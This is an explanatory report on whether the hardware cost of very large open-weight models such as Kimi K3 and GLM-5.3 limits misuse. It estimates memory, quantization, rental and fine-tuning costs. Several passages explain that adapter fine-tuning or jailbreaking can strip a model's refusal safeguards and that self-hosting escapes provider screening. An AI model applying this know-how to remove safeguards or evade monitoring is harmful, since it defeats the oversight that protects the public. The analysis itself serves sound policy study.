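# How far the hardware needs of large open-weight AI models limit their misuse

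## What large open-weight models are and why their size might limit misuse

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and, with suitable hardware, run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training. As Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains, a training algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model predicts text well, and their final values hold much of what the model has learned. Running the trained model to get output is called inference. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, pieces roughly as long as a short word, and companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token.

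The largest open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to TechNews 科技新報's *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). Running a model of that size takes servers full of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Each server, or node, commonly holds eight data-centre GPUs. Few people own such hardware, so most people who want to use K3 pay a hosted provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. The provider can turn customers away, filter their requests and tighten its rules long after the weights are released.

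A model's size might stop some people from misusing it even though the file is free. This obstacle, the hardware barrier, is the cost and difficulty of getting enough hardware to run or fine-tune a large model oneself.

### A file that nobody can take back

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where customers send text and receive text back, so it can cut off any or all of them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, whether inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time.

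Moonshot could not do that to K3, because every downloaded copy would keep working even if the company closed its own service. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that a distribution site such as Hugging Face, where developers post their models, can take the files down, but anyone who already has them can share them by other routes. The French company Mistral AI released the weights of its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that has no central server to shut down.

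A developer also cannot patch copies of a model that other people hold. It can only publish a corrected version and hope that they switch. People often update ordinary software because its flaws endanger them. But when the flaw is that a model will help with an attack, anyone who wants that help has good reason to keep the old version.

Users can also alter the file. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, but fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a released model's behaviour, can undo this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) lists fine-tuning as a way round built-in protections, alongside jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the safeguards fail to trigger. One form of fine-tuning, adapter training, needs less computing power because it leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small added set. NTIA pointed out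 that whoever removes the safeguards can then give the altered model away. This makes fine-tuning harder to guard against than inference, because one person with the hardware to fine-tune a model can supply the altered version to everyone else, whereas each person who runs it still needs the hardware for inference.

Self-hosting means running a model without a hosted provider. Users can do this on their own hardware, or they can rent GPU servers by the hour and load their own copy of the model onto them. A hosted provider can screen every request because its servers process the text. A GPU rental company knows the customer's account and how long the chips ran, but ordinarily sees none of the text. If the user owns the machine, no outside company sees anything. NTIA counted this privacy as a benefit for hospitals, financial firms and others, but also as a limit on anyone's ability to monitor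 misuse.

### Five things that must all be true

Spelled out, the case for the hardware barrier as a protection against misuse has five links:

1. The harmful capability exists only in large models.
2. Most people who want it cannot run such a model themselves.
3. They therefore use hosted providers.
4. Those providers can identify, refuse or stop them.
5. People who are refused cannot go elsewhere.

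Customer screening limits misuse only if all providers do it well, because a customer rejected by one provider can otherwise sign up with a less careful one the same day.

The hardware needs of a large model like K3 do not limit some harms, because small models are enough to cause them. NTIA reported in 2024 that people were already using open models with well under 10 billion parameters to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. One image generator it named, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters. NTIA also noted that a deepfake video can be made on a personal computer. Hardware needs can limit misuse only when it depends on abilities that come with scale. The candidates that worried NTIA most on public-safety grounds were help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Even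 for these, parameter count is a rough guide to ability. NTIA gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks.

Most people cannot run a large model on their own hardware, but that barrier may not stop the few who would do the most damage, such as a state intelligence service. GPU rental weakens the barrier further, because people can use a node without buying one. For many would-be users, the main obstacles are then the rental bill, an account with a rental company and the skill to set up the model.

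The first days of K3 make it plausible that users of the biggest models will mostly go to hosted providers. 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, describes the bar to deploying the model oneself as very high and counts six inference platforms outside China that supported it on release day. (One of the six, vLLM, is free software for running models on one's own servers rather than a hosting service.) Moonshot needed the help, because demand had outrun its computing capacity and it had stopped taking new subscriptions within three days of unveiling K3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a developer use computing capacity that other companies have already built.

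It is less clear whether providers can identify misusers. They rely on acceptable-use policies, which are contractual lists of forbidden uses, and know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity before or during service. When Anthropic, a leading developer, shut down service in June, it could cut off everyone at short notice but could not separate the customers it had to stop serving from those it could keep. Identifying would-be attackers is harder than sorting customers by nationality.

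Having many hosts makes self-hosting less necessary, but it also gives a customer refused by one host more places to try. Willison (2026), a programmer, found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out. Moonshot keeps some legal control over the larger hosts. Willison notes that under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. The clause doesn't cover smaller hosts, and NTIA had already warned that restrictions in model licences can be hard to enforce.

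### Where the argument came from

An early version of the argument that a model's size might limit misuse appears in an appendix to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The paper is mainly about how developers of closed models can respond to a danger discovered after launch, by blocking users, capping their usage, removing features or shutting the model down. O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote that none of this carried over to open models such as BLOOM or Llama 2, for which they called the restrictions "largely unenforceable". The appendix, which draws heavily on unpublished work by the researcher Lennart Heim, offers a partial remedy.

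Most AI deployments, especially large ones, run on clusters that cloud companies own. O'Brien and colleagues gave three reasons for this: serving many users takes a lot of computing; big models need so much memory that it is worth spreading them over many GPUs, most of which are in data centres; and cloud computing is usually the cheapest per calculation. A cloud company could therefore detect a harmful deployment, identify who was behind it and turn it off, even where the model's developer could do nothing. O'Brien and colleagues compared this to websites that sell illegal drugs, whose operators often stay anonymous, although the authorities can still have the servers shut down.

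O'Brien and colleagues proposed reports on how much computing each customer uses, a direct line between law enforcement and cloud companies, and identity checks on anyone renting more than a certain amount of computing. Their example for the identity checks was a new customer renting over 1,000 chips for three months, which is at least 125 eight-GPU nodes. Someone who wants a private copy of one model for personal use needs a small fraction of that and would fall well below such a threshold. Of the three reasons, only the one about memory depends on the model's size; the other two concern the scale of the service and the price of computing. For models already released, the proposals were meant to help attribute and shut down large harmful deployments after an incident, not to keep individual misusers away from a model.

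NTIA studied open weights the following year, as instructed by an executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. It wrote that users can run an open model on a local machine or on computing they buy from a cloud service. It said only that large or heavily used models are "more likely" to be in commercial data centres, and raised this as a factor in whether legal tools such as takedown requests could work.

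NTIA was less reassuring about who could misuse such weights. It warned that, without restrictions on sharing, models that create new biological or cyber threats could serve a range of actors "from foreign nations to amateur technologists". It attached no condition about hardware to that warning, yet it said the benefits of open weights for competition and research might depend on whether people also had access to computing power. A shortage of GPUs that holds back a university laboratory should also hold back an amateur who intends harm, so a full account of the risk would have made the same allowance for limited hardware.

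In July 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence was too thin either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks. It judged that no model, open or closed, gave people more help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could already find on the internet, but said that this might change with later models. By July 2026, both the American and the Chinese governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls that miss their aims, still supports working through intermediaries and urges policymakers concerned with misuse to recognise that firms providing access to models are "often best positioned".

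### The models that made it concrete

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was a capable open model that hardly anyone could run at home. It is a dense model, which means it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small routing component selects a few of many blocks of parameters, called experts, for each token. The next token may need different experts, so whoever runs the model must keep all of them available. This design reduces the computation per token but not the storage needed. Quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, reduces the storage needed but also lowers quality somewhat.

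In the summer of 2026, the large open-weight models whose size might limit misuse are GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website, and 张 puts its active parameters at 104 billion. It uses about a quarter as many parameters for each token as Llama 3.1 405B but has to keep nearly seven times as many available.

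## Working out what hardware a model needs to run or be fine-tuned

Memory decides whether a machine can run a model at all. The amount needed is a sum of three terms:

> memory to run = total parameters × bytes per parameter + attention state + overhead

The first term is usually the largest, and calculating it requires only the model's published parameter count. A byte is eight bits, so each parameter takes 2 bytes at 16 bits, 1 byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. A billion parameters at 1 byte each fill one gigabyte (GB).

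The attention state, or KV cache, stores what the model has computed about the text so far. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once.

Overhead is the memory needed for the calculation itself. The launch commands on GPUStack's page for *GLM-5.3-W4A8*, a compressed version of GLM-5.3, let the serving software use 90 to 92 per cent of each GPU's memory, so a tenth of the memory is a sensible allowance.

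The memory a model needs can be compared with the total GPU memory in a node. A node with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs (80 GB each) has 640 GB. Eight H200s (141 GB each) have 1,128 GB, eight B200s (180 GB each) have 1,440 GB, and eight B300s (288 GB each) have 2,304 GB. AMD's MI355X also has 288 GB per GPU.

### Four models and the nodes that hold them

For each of four models, the table gives the first term of the sum and the smallest of these nodes that can hold the weights in the form the developer released.

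| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Smallest single node, as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB | 8 × H200 (16 bits) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB | 8 × H200 (8 bits) |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 1,507 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB | 8 × H200 (mostly 8 bits) |
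| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | not released | not released | 1,400 GB | 8 × B300 (mostly 4 bits; really 1,561 GB) |

Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), explains that the 16-bit model does not fit in one machine with eight H100s, so Meta ran it on 16 GPUs in two machines. At 8 bits, the model fits in one of those machines with 235 GB to spare, and at 4 bits it fits in three or four of the eight GPUs. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* sets no minimum hardware requirement, because the hardware needed depends on the model, the speed wanted and the budget. Llama models can also run on ordinary processors, according to the same page.

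At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 is 31 GB too large for the memory of an H100 node. At 4 bits, it fits on two B300s, according to vLLM (2026).

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the model 753 billion parameters, while other pages give 743 or 744 billion. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* traces the larger number to a count of everything in the file and the smaller one to Z.ai's headline figure for GLM-5, an earlier model in the same family. The gap is about the size of one layer of experts, and the file contains one extra layer, which drafts tokens ahead of time to speed up output. The model card doesn't give the number of active parameters, so the table uses Z.ai's figure for GLM-5, 40 billion. The deployment instructions in vLLM's *GLM-5.3* confirm that the released version runs on a single node of eight H200s.

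Kimi K3 shows why the file size is a better guide than multiplying parameters by bytes per parameter. At half a byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, the model would take up 1,400 GB and just fit in a B200 node. But the files that Hyperstack, a GPU rental company, downloaded came to 1,560.94 GB, which is too large. Part of the difference comes from the 4-bit format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor to every group of 32 weights and so uses 4.25 bits per weight. The rest comes from the parts of the model outside the experts, which Moonshot left at 16 bits. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives the minimum as 16 B200s or a single node of eight B300s. Eight MI355Xs also work, according to vLLM's K3 instructions.

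Older chips can also run K3, but more of them are needed. For H200s, vLLM's recommended command uses two nodes. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s across four nodes the day after Moonshot released the weights, although H100s were not on vLLM's list. The model was ready to answer prompts eleven minutes after Hyperstack started the software.

### The memory that a conversation takes

For Llama 3.1 405B, the attention state takes 516 kilobytes per token, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek that compares several models. The figure follows from the model's design. In each of its 126 layers, the model stores two vectors (a key and a value) for each of 8 groups of attention heads, and each vector has 128 numbers of 2 bytes:

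> 126 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes per token

The model accepts up to 128k tokens of context, as *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) notes. That is 131,072 tokens, so one conversation of full length needs

> 516,096 bytes × 131,072 ≈ 68 GB

on top of the weights. With 16-bit weights the total is 878 GB, and with 8-bit weights 473 GB.

Each further conversation of that length adds another 68 GB. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference, notes that the state grows in proportion to the number of simultaneous requests. With a tenth of its memory held back, an H100 node has 576 GB, enough for the 8-bit weights and two full-length conversations at once, but not three. A hosting provider with hundreds of customers needs far more hardware, but someone who wants a private copy for one purpose needs room for only one conversation, often a short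 one.

This term is smaller in newer models. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all its attention heads into one short vector per layer, so it needs only 70 kilobytes per token, or about 9 GB for a conversation as long as Llama's maximum. GLM-5.3 uses a similar compression. K3 goes further by keeping a state of fixed size in 69 of its 93 layers, according to its model card, so only the other 24 need more memory as the conversation grows.

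The simple sum overestimates how many tokens fit in memory. For GLM-5.3 at 8 bits, an eight-GPU node with 141 GB per GPU has about 370 GB left after loading the weights. At roughly 45 kilobytes per token, that should hold 8 million tokens, but GPUStack measured room for only 608,128. Some of the shortfall is overhead, but most of it arises because the usual way of splitting such a model gives every GPU its own copy of the compressed state. Using GLM-5.3's full million-token context therefore requires a node with more memory or smaller weights. vLLM recommends eight B200s, while GPUStack fit 1.26 million tokens on the original node by reducing the expert weights to 4 bits.

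### Why a mixture-of-experts model saves computation but not memory

GLM-5.3 has 75 layers with 256 experts each. Each expert consists of three matrices of 6,144 by 2,048 numbers, or 37.7 million parameters. Together the experts have 725 billion parameters, nearly the whole model. For each token, the router picks 8 experts per layer, about 23 billion parameters. The always-active parts, mainly attention, bring this to about 40 billion, so the GPU does about as much arithmetic per token as it would for a 40-billion-parameter model.

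The unused experts must also be kept in memory, because the model will soon use them. If the router chose experts evenly, any given expert would have a 96 per cent chance of being used at least once within 100 tokens, or about a paragraph of text. Keeping an expert on disk instead would delay every token that needed it.

The saving does show up in speed. To produce a token, the hardware has to read every active parameter from memory once, and for a single user this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. That gives an upper bound:

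> maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. A server processor with twelve channels of fast ordinary memory (DDR5) has a bandwidth of about 576 GB per second. This is a small fraction of a data-centre GPU's bandwidth, but the memory is much cheaper per gigabyte. The next table applies the formula to this server, with all weights at 4 bits. The last column shows the bound for a hypothetical dense model with the same total number of parameters.

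| Model | Read per token | Upper bound at 576 GB/s | Same size, but dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 203 GB | 3 tokens/s | 3 tokens/s |
| Kimi K3 | 52 GB | 11 tokens/s | 0.4 tokens/s |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 GB | 29 tokens/s | 1.5 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.5 GB | 31 tokens/s | 1.7 tokens/s |

At these rates, a 2,000-token answer takes almost 12 minutes from Llama, 3 minutes from K3 and a little over a minute from GLM-5.3. A dense model of K3's size would take well over an hour. Ordinary server memory is therefore tolerable for a mixture-of-experts model but close to useless for a very large dense one. The hardware barrier seemed solid for Llama 3.1 405B, but it is weaker for the models that came after it, even though they are larger.

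The bound for K3 is too high because it assumes 4 bits for every parameter, while the released files store only the experts at 4 bits. From the dimensions on the model card, the experts chosen for each token make up about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters. The remaining 55 billion, which are used for every token, take 2 bytes each, or 110 GB. The processor therefore has to read nearly 140 GB per token in total, which lowers the bound to about 4 tokens a second. An owner can recover the lost speed by putting the 55 billion parameters on one or two GPUs and keeping only the experts in ordinary memory. That memory then has to deliver only about 26 GB per token, which would allow about 22 tokens a second.

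Featherless also estimates 11 tokens a second for K3 and expects real speeds to be well below that. It considers this good enough for jobs left running overnight but not for an AI agent. Featherless sells hosted access to models, so it benefits from this conclusion, but token counts from SemiAnalysis support it. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 used about 75,000 output tokens per task at maximum effort on Z.ai's private coding benchmark. That many tokens would take 43 minutes at 29 tokens a second and nearly two hours at K3's 11. A patient user could accept those times, but someone who wants to run hundreds of attempts in parallel could not.

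The bound is much less useful for predicting speed on fast hardware. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for one K3 user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. That is about an eighth of the speed their combined bandwidth would allow if they only had to read the nearly 140 GB each token requires, partly because the GPUs also have to exchange results. Compressing the weights further does not always increase speed. On eight H20s, a GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, GPUStack got 86 tokens a second from GLM-5.3 at 8 bits and only 66 at 4 bits, because the chip had bandwidth to spare and lost time unpacking the compressed weights.

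Speculative decoding can also produce several tokens from one reading of the weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This raised vLLM's figure for K3 from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The gain should be smaller with slow memory, because each guessed token may need different experts, adding to the data the processor must read.

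### What quantization costs in quality

Quantizing a model to as few as 4 bits does little harm to its performance. The best evidence for GLM-5.3 comes from GPUStack, which cut the experts from 8 bits to 4, left the rest at the precision Z.ai had released, and ran both versions with the same prompts. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, each asked four times, the 8-bit version answered 89.65 per cent correctly and the 4-bit version 90.28 per cent. The difference is five answers out of 792, which is noise. GPUStack also measured each version's error in predicting unseen text. It rose from 0.8929 to 0.8940 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information), far less than the variation between passages. The files shrank from 756 GB to 400 GB, so the model fits on four 141 GB GPUs instead of eight.

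Other results are similar. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, already had 4-bit weights when a user converted it to another 4-bit format that also rounds intermediate results to 4 bits. Its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 89.62 to 89.05 per cent, according to *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4*, the converted model's page on Hugging Face.

GPUStack's comparison lists a much larger loss for another 4-bit GLM-5.3, PhalaCloud's *GLM-5.3-W4AFP8*. It was 0.282 nats per token worse than the 16-bit original, hundreds of times the loss that GPUStack found against the 8-bit version. The two losses are not comparable, because PhalaCloud used different text and a different baseline. But PhalaCloud's model still scored 182 out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond, which illustrates that a model can get worse at predicting text without losing marks on a multiple-choice test. These tests provide little evidence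 of how well a model would do on a task of several hours in which small errors accumulate.

People who want a smaller version of a model rarely have to make it themselves. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August 2026, and noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that by 2 September the compressed versions included three in Nvidia's 4-bit format. ressl's *GLM-5.3-NVFP4* describes one such conversion, which reduced the model from 1,507 GB to 465 GB. It took 292 seconds on three workstation GPUs, which could handle a model five times larger than their combined memory because they processed it piece by piece. Robert Ressl, who made the conversion, had not yet tested the result, but he notes that a 4-bit GLM-5.2, which has the same architecture, runs on seven of those 96 GB workstation cards, so it doesn't need a data-centre node.

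There is less evidence on compression below 4 bits. Featherless lists compressed versions of K3 at 861, 594 and 466 GB, or about 2.5, 1.7 and 1.3 bits per parameter. It describes the 861 GB version as the smallest that still behaves like the original model, and warns that the other two lose enough on code and tool use to make published benchmark results meaningless. It gives no measurements to support either claim.

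There is little reason to run a heavily compressed model if a smaller one does better in the same memory. The most compressed version of K3 takes 466 GB, while GLM-5.3 at 4 bits takes 465 GB or less, with almost no measured loss in performance. Uncompressed, the two models got the same score on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to SemiAnalysis. GLM-5.3 is therefore very likely the better choice with that much memory. This also holds for some dangerous abilities. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks within the shorter time limit and K3 completed 36.

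K3's hardware needs are therefore only one factor in judging its release. A would-be misuser without a B300 node can run a comparable model on half an H200 node instead of severely degrading K3 to make it fit.

### What fine-tuning adds

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter and takes far more memory than inference. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, each parameter needs:

- 2 bytes for the weight at 16 bits
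- 2 bytes for its gradient, the direction in which training should move it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that small changes are not lost to rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients

That makes 16 bytes per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B therefore needs 6.5 TB, or eleven H100 nodes. GLM-5.3 needs 12 TB, and K3 needs about 45 TB, or twenty B300 nodes. As before, the total parameter count matters, because any expert may be used, and therefore changed, during training. Lower-precision training can reduce these numbers, but they don't include the intermediate results that training has to keep in memory.

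Adapter training avoids most of this. Beside each fixed weight matrix *W* it trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to *W*. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank. GLM-5.3 has some matrices of 6,144 by 12,288 numbers, or 75 million parameters each. A rank-16 adapter for one of them has 16 × (6,144 + 12,288) = 294,912 parameters, about 0.4 per cent as many. Only these need gradients and running averages, and the fixed weights can stay quantized:

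> memory for adapter training = size of the fixed weights + 16 bytes × adapter parameters + intermediate results

For Llama 3.1 405B, the fixed weights take 203 GB at 4 bits. Rank-16 adapters on all the large matrices in its layers have about 620 million parameters and need 10 GB. A training example of 4,096 tokens adds around 17 GB if the software keeps only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest. The total is about 230 GB, which is less than 4% of what full training needs and fits on four H100s.

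The memory needed to fine-tune a mixture-of-experts model depends heavily on where the adapters go. Putting a rank-16 adapter on every expert matrix in GLM-5.3 would create 7.5 billion new parameters, which need 120 GB. Together with 400 GB of fixed weights, that fits easily in one H200 node. Doing the same for K3 would need about 420 GB on top of its 1,561 GB of fixed weights, which only just fits in a B300 node. Adapters on the attention layers alone would need far less memory. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) cites methods designed specifically for these models, including MixLoRA and PERFT.

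These calculations cover only memory. A successful training run also needs software that can fine-tune a model with 4-bit weights, suitable data and some skill. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 at one point listed 37 quantized versions and only 3 fine-tuned ones, which suggests that few people try to fine-tune the model or succeed at it, though anyone who altered it for a harmful purpose might not list their version.

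Adapter training needs about as much memory as inference, so anyone who can run one of these models privately can probably also fine-tune it with adapters. Full training is better for teaching a model a large new body of knowledge, but changing how readily it refuses is a much smaller alteration. The twenty nodes that full training of K3 would take are therefore the wrong figure for judging whether somebody will remove its safeguards.

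### Common mistakes

The active parameter count is used to estimate a model's speed, but its memory needs depend on the total count. Using the active count to estimate memory makes a model look far easier to run than it is. K3's 104 billion active parameters at 4 bits come to 52 GB, which would fit on one H100, but the model's files are thirty times larger.

Some people also subtract the savings from quantizing a model that its developer has already quantized. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for K3, the publisher of a hardware guide assumed that the weights were 16-bit, calculated their size after compression to 4 bits and concluded that eight H100s would be enough. Another user objected that K3 is natively 4-bit and that the guide's own estimate of 1,540 GB exceeded the 640 GB of memory in eight H100s. The publisher first insisted that the files were 16-bit, then corrected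 the guide. Because K3 is already 4-bit, the "4-bit" version that Featherless lists is 1.51 TB, only 50 GB smaller than the lossless one.

Labels can also mislead in smaller ways. Hugging Face may show about 370 billion parameters for GPUStack's version of GLM-5.3, although the model still has all 753 billion. This is because the site counts storage slots, and each slot holds eight 4-bit weights. GPUStack lists the official release as 704 GB but means 704 gibibytes, a unit about 7 per cent larger, so the files take 756 GB.

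The opposite error is to mistake a developer's recommended production cluster for the minimum. In its launch announcement, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for K3 because inference becomes more efficient when many chips share fast connections. Nvidia's deployment guide uses 32 H200s for one copy of the model, twice as many as vLLM's command does. These figures suit a company with thousands of paying customers, but one person running one conversation needs eight B300s. An assessment based on Moonshot's 64 would overstate the hardware barrier eightfold.

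## Pricing each way of running or modifying a model

Someone who wants to use GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 can buy a node, rent GPUs by the hour, link several small desktop machines, run the model slowly from ordinary memory, or pay a hosted provider per token. For a handful of questions, a provider charges less than a dollar, while renting a node costs tens of dollars. The six-figure sums that make these models seem unaffordable apply to people who want fast, private access for months.

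### Buying a node

In September 2026, Featherless put the price of a server with eight H200s at $320,000 to $420,000, typically about $370,000. One such server can hold GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it. K3 needs two, which cost about $740,000 before power, cooling, networking and staff. Each server draws around 10 kilowatts under load, far more than a household socket can deliver. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds roughly $10,000 a year per server.

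For that money, a single user of GLM-5.3 gets text much faster than anyone can read. GPUStack got 86 tokens a second from eight H20s, and H200s should do at least as well. The buyer also needs somewhere to put a data-centre server and the skills to maintain it and set up the model.

### Renting GPUs by the hour

Rental prices for the H200 vary widely between companies and have risen quickly. In July, Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) listed prices from $3.49 per GPU-hour, its own rate, to about $6.87 at Amazon's cloud. Featherless found a median of $4.29 in early September, with the cheapest offer at $3.00. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) gives $4.59, compared with $10.00 to $10.60 at the largest cloud companies. By 28 November the price was $6.88, up 14.7 per cent in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises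 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The exact size of the rise is uncertain because the figures don't all measure the same thing (EconoTimes uses an "implied" market price) and because three of the four publishers rent out GPUs or sell access to models.

The next table turns the September median and the late-November prices into an hourly bill for hardware that can hold each model.

| Model and hardware | At Featherless's September median | At EconoTimes' 28 November prices |
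|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, 8 × H200 | $34 | $55 |
| GLM-5.3 at 4 bits, 8 × H100 | no figure | $24 |
| Kimi K3, 16 × H200 | $69 | $110 |
| Kimi K3, 8 × B300 | no figure | $87 |
| Kimi K3, 32 × H100 | no figure | $94 |

Renting sixteen H200s continuously at the September median price costs about $50,000 a month. Featherless uses this figure to argue that renting GPUs doesn't avoid the cost of buying them. Renting the same GPUs for one hour costs about $69, but Featherless sells monthly access and has little reason to emphasize the hourly price. Whether the price deters someone depends almost entirely on how many hours they need.

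At 10 gigabits per second, K3's files take about 21 minutes to download, and Hyperstack's copy then took eleven minutes to start, so a renter pays for more than half an hour before getting the first answer. At 1 gigabit per second, the download alone takes three and a half hours, which costs about $300 in B300 time. GLM-5.3 is half the size, so it downloads in half the time.

Many large clouds rent H200s only as whole servers of eight. This is inconvenient for someone who wants to test a small program on one GPU, but running GLM-5.3 takes all eight anyway.

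Renting also takes less skill than it used to. Vast.ai, a GPU marketplace, offers templates for K3. The customer picks a version of the model and some hardware, and the template starts the serving software. A customer who uses one B300 node also doesn't have to link several servers, which is the harder part of running K3 on older chips. Somebody comfortable with a command line can probably manage this in an afternoon. However, Vast.ai has an interest in making it sound easy, and a template doesn't help much when something goes wrong.

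Availability may be a bigger obstacle than price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) compares renting GPUs in early 2026 to booking seats on the last flight out. Jarvislabs warns that GPUs listed as "available" on a price page often have a waiting list. Someone who can wait a few days will probably get a node, but might not get one at a particular hour. The shortage may be easing. In early December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who think that some AI companies committed to more servers than they can use.

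### Linking small machines

A user in the discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for K3 proposes running the model on 16 linked DGX Sparks, small Nvidia desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each. Together they have 2,048 GB, enough for K3's 1,561 GB. The user says anyone can buy the parts from ordinary shops, puts the cost at about $100,000 including network cables, and calls this the minimum price of running K3.

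The user doesn't report a speed, but the bandwidth formula gives a rough guess. Each Spark reads its memory at 273 GB per second, and K3 needs nearly 140 GB per token, so sixteen Sparks sharing the work perfectly would produce 31 tokens a second. vLLM's sixteen data-centre GPUs reached about an eighth of their theoretical maximum when serving a single user, and the same fraction here would be 4 tokens a second. The real figure could easily be half or twice that. At any speed in that range, the machine would take several minutes to generate a long answer, but it fits in a cupboard and involves no outside company.

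GLM-5.3 is much cheaper to run this way. GPUStack's 4-bit version takes 400 GB, which fits in four Sparks, and these cost about $25,000 at the same price per machine. The upper bound on speed is just over 50 tokens a second. This route takes more skill than renting a node from a template, because the builder has to configure the network and split the model across the machines.

### Running slowly from ordinary or second-hand memory

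People who can accept a few tokens a second can spend far less than $100,000. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters, reportedly ran at 4 tokens a second on a machine with a 12 GB gaming graphics card and 768 GB of Optane, a type of memory that Intel has stopped making. Optane is slower than ordinary memory, but it has a large capacity and is cheap second-hand.

K3 wouldn't fit in that machine, but GLM-5.3 at 4 bits would. It uses about 40 billion parameters per token, compared with 32 billion for K2.5, so it should run at about 3 tokens a second. A 2,000-token answer would take about eleven minutes.

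Estimates for K3 from the same Hugging Face discussion are rougher. One user guesses that a cluster with four server processors and 32 memory modules might get close to 5 tokens a second and would cost at least $10,000. That price looks too low now that memory chips are scarce. Another user suggests an old media computer with 32 GB of memory that reads the experts from its solid-state drive as needed. The user expects it to generate 0.05 tokens a second and give "several responses a day". That speed produces 4,320 tokens a day, including the reasoning that K3 always generates before it answers, so one or two short responses are more likely.

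Disk streaming is available for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. One user who tried it with Colibri, a program built for the purpose, got 0.3 tokens a second and did not recommend it, but said others with better processors had reached 2 or 3. None of these people published a careful measurement, but they agree that a hobbyist who is willing to tinker and wait can generate text with a very large model at home for the price of a used computer.

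### Paying a hosted provider

Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the model's launch in August 2026. Cached input, which the server has recently processed and kept, costs $0.26 per million tokens. Moonshot's K3 costs more, at $3.00 per million tokens for input, $0.30 for cached input and $15.00 for output, according to the company's price list as updated on 27 October (Kimi, 2026).

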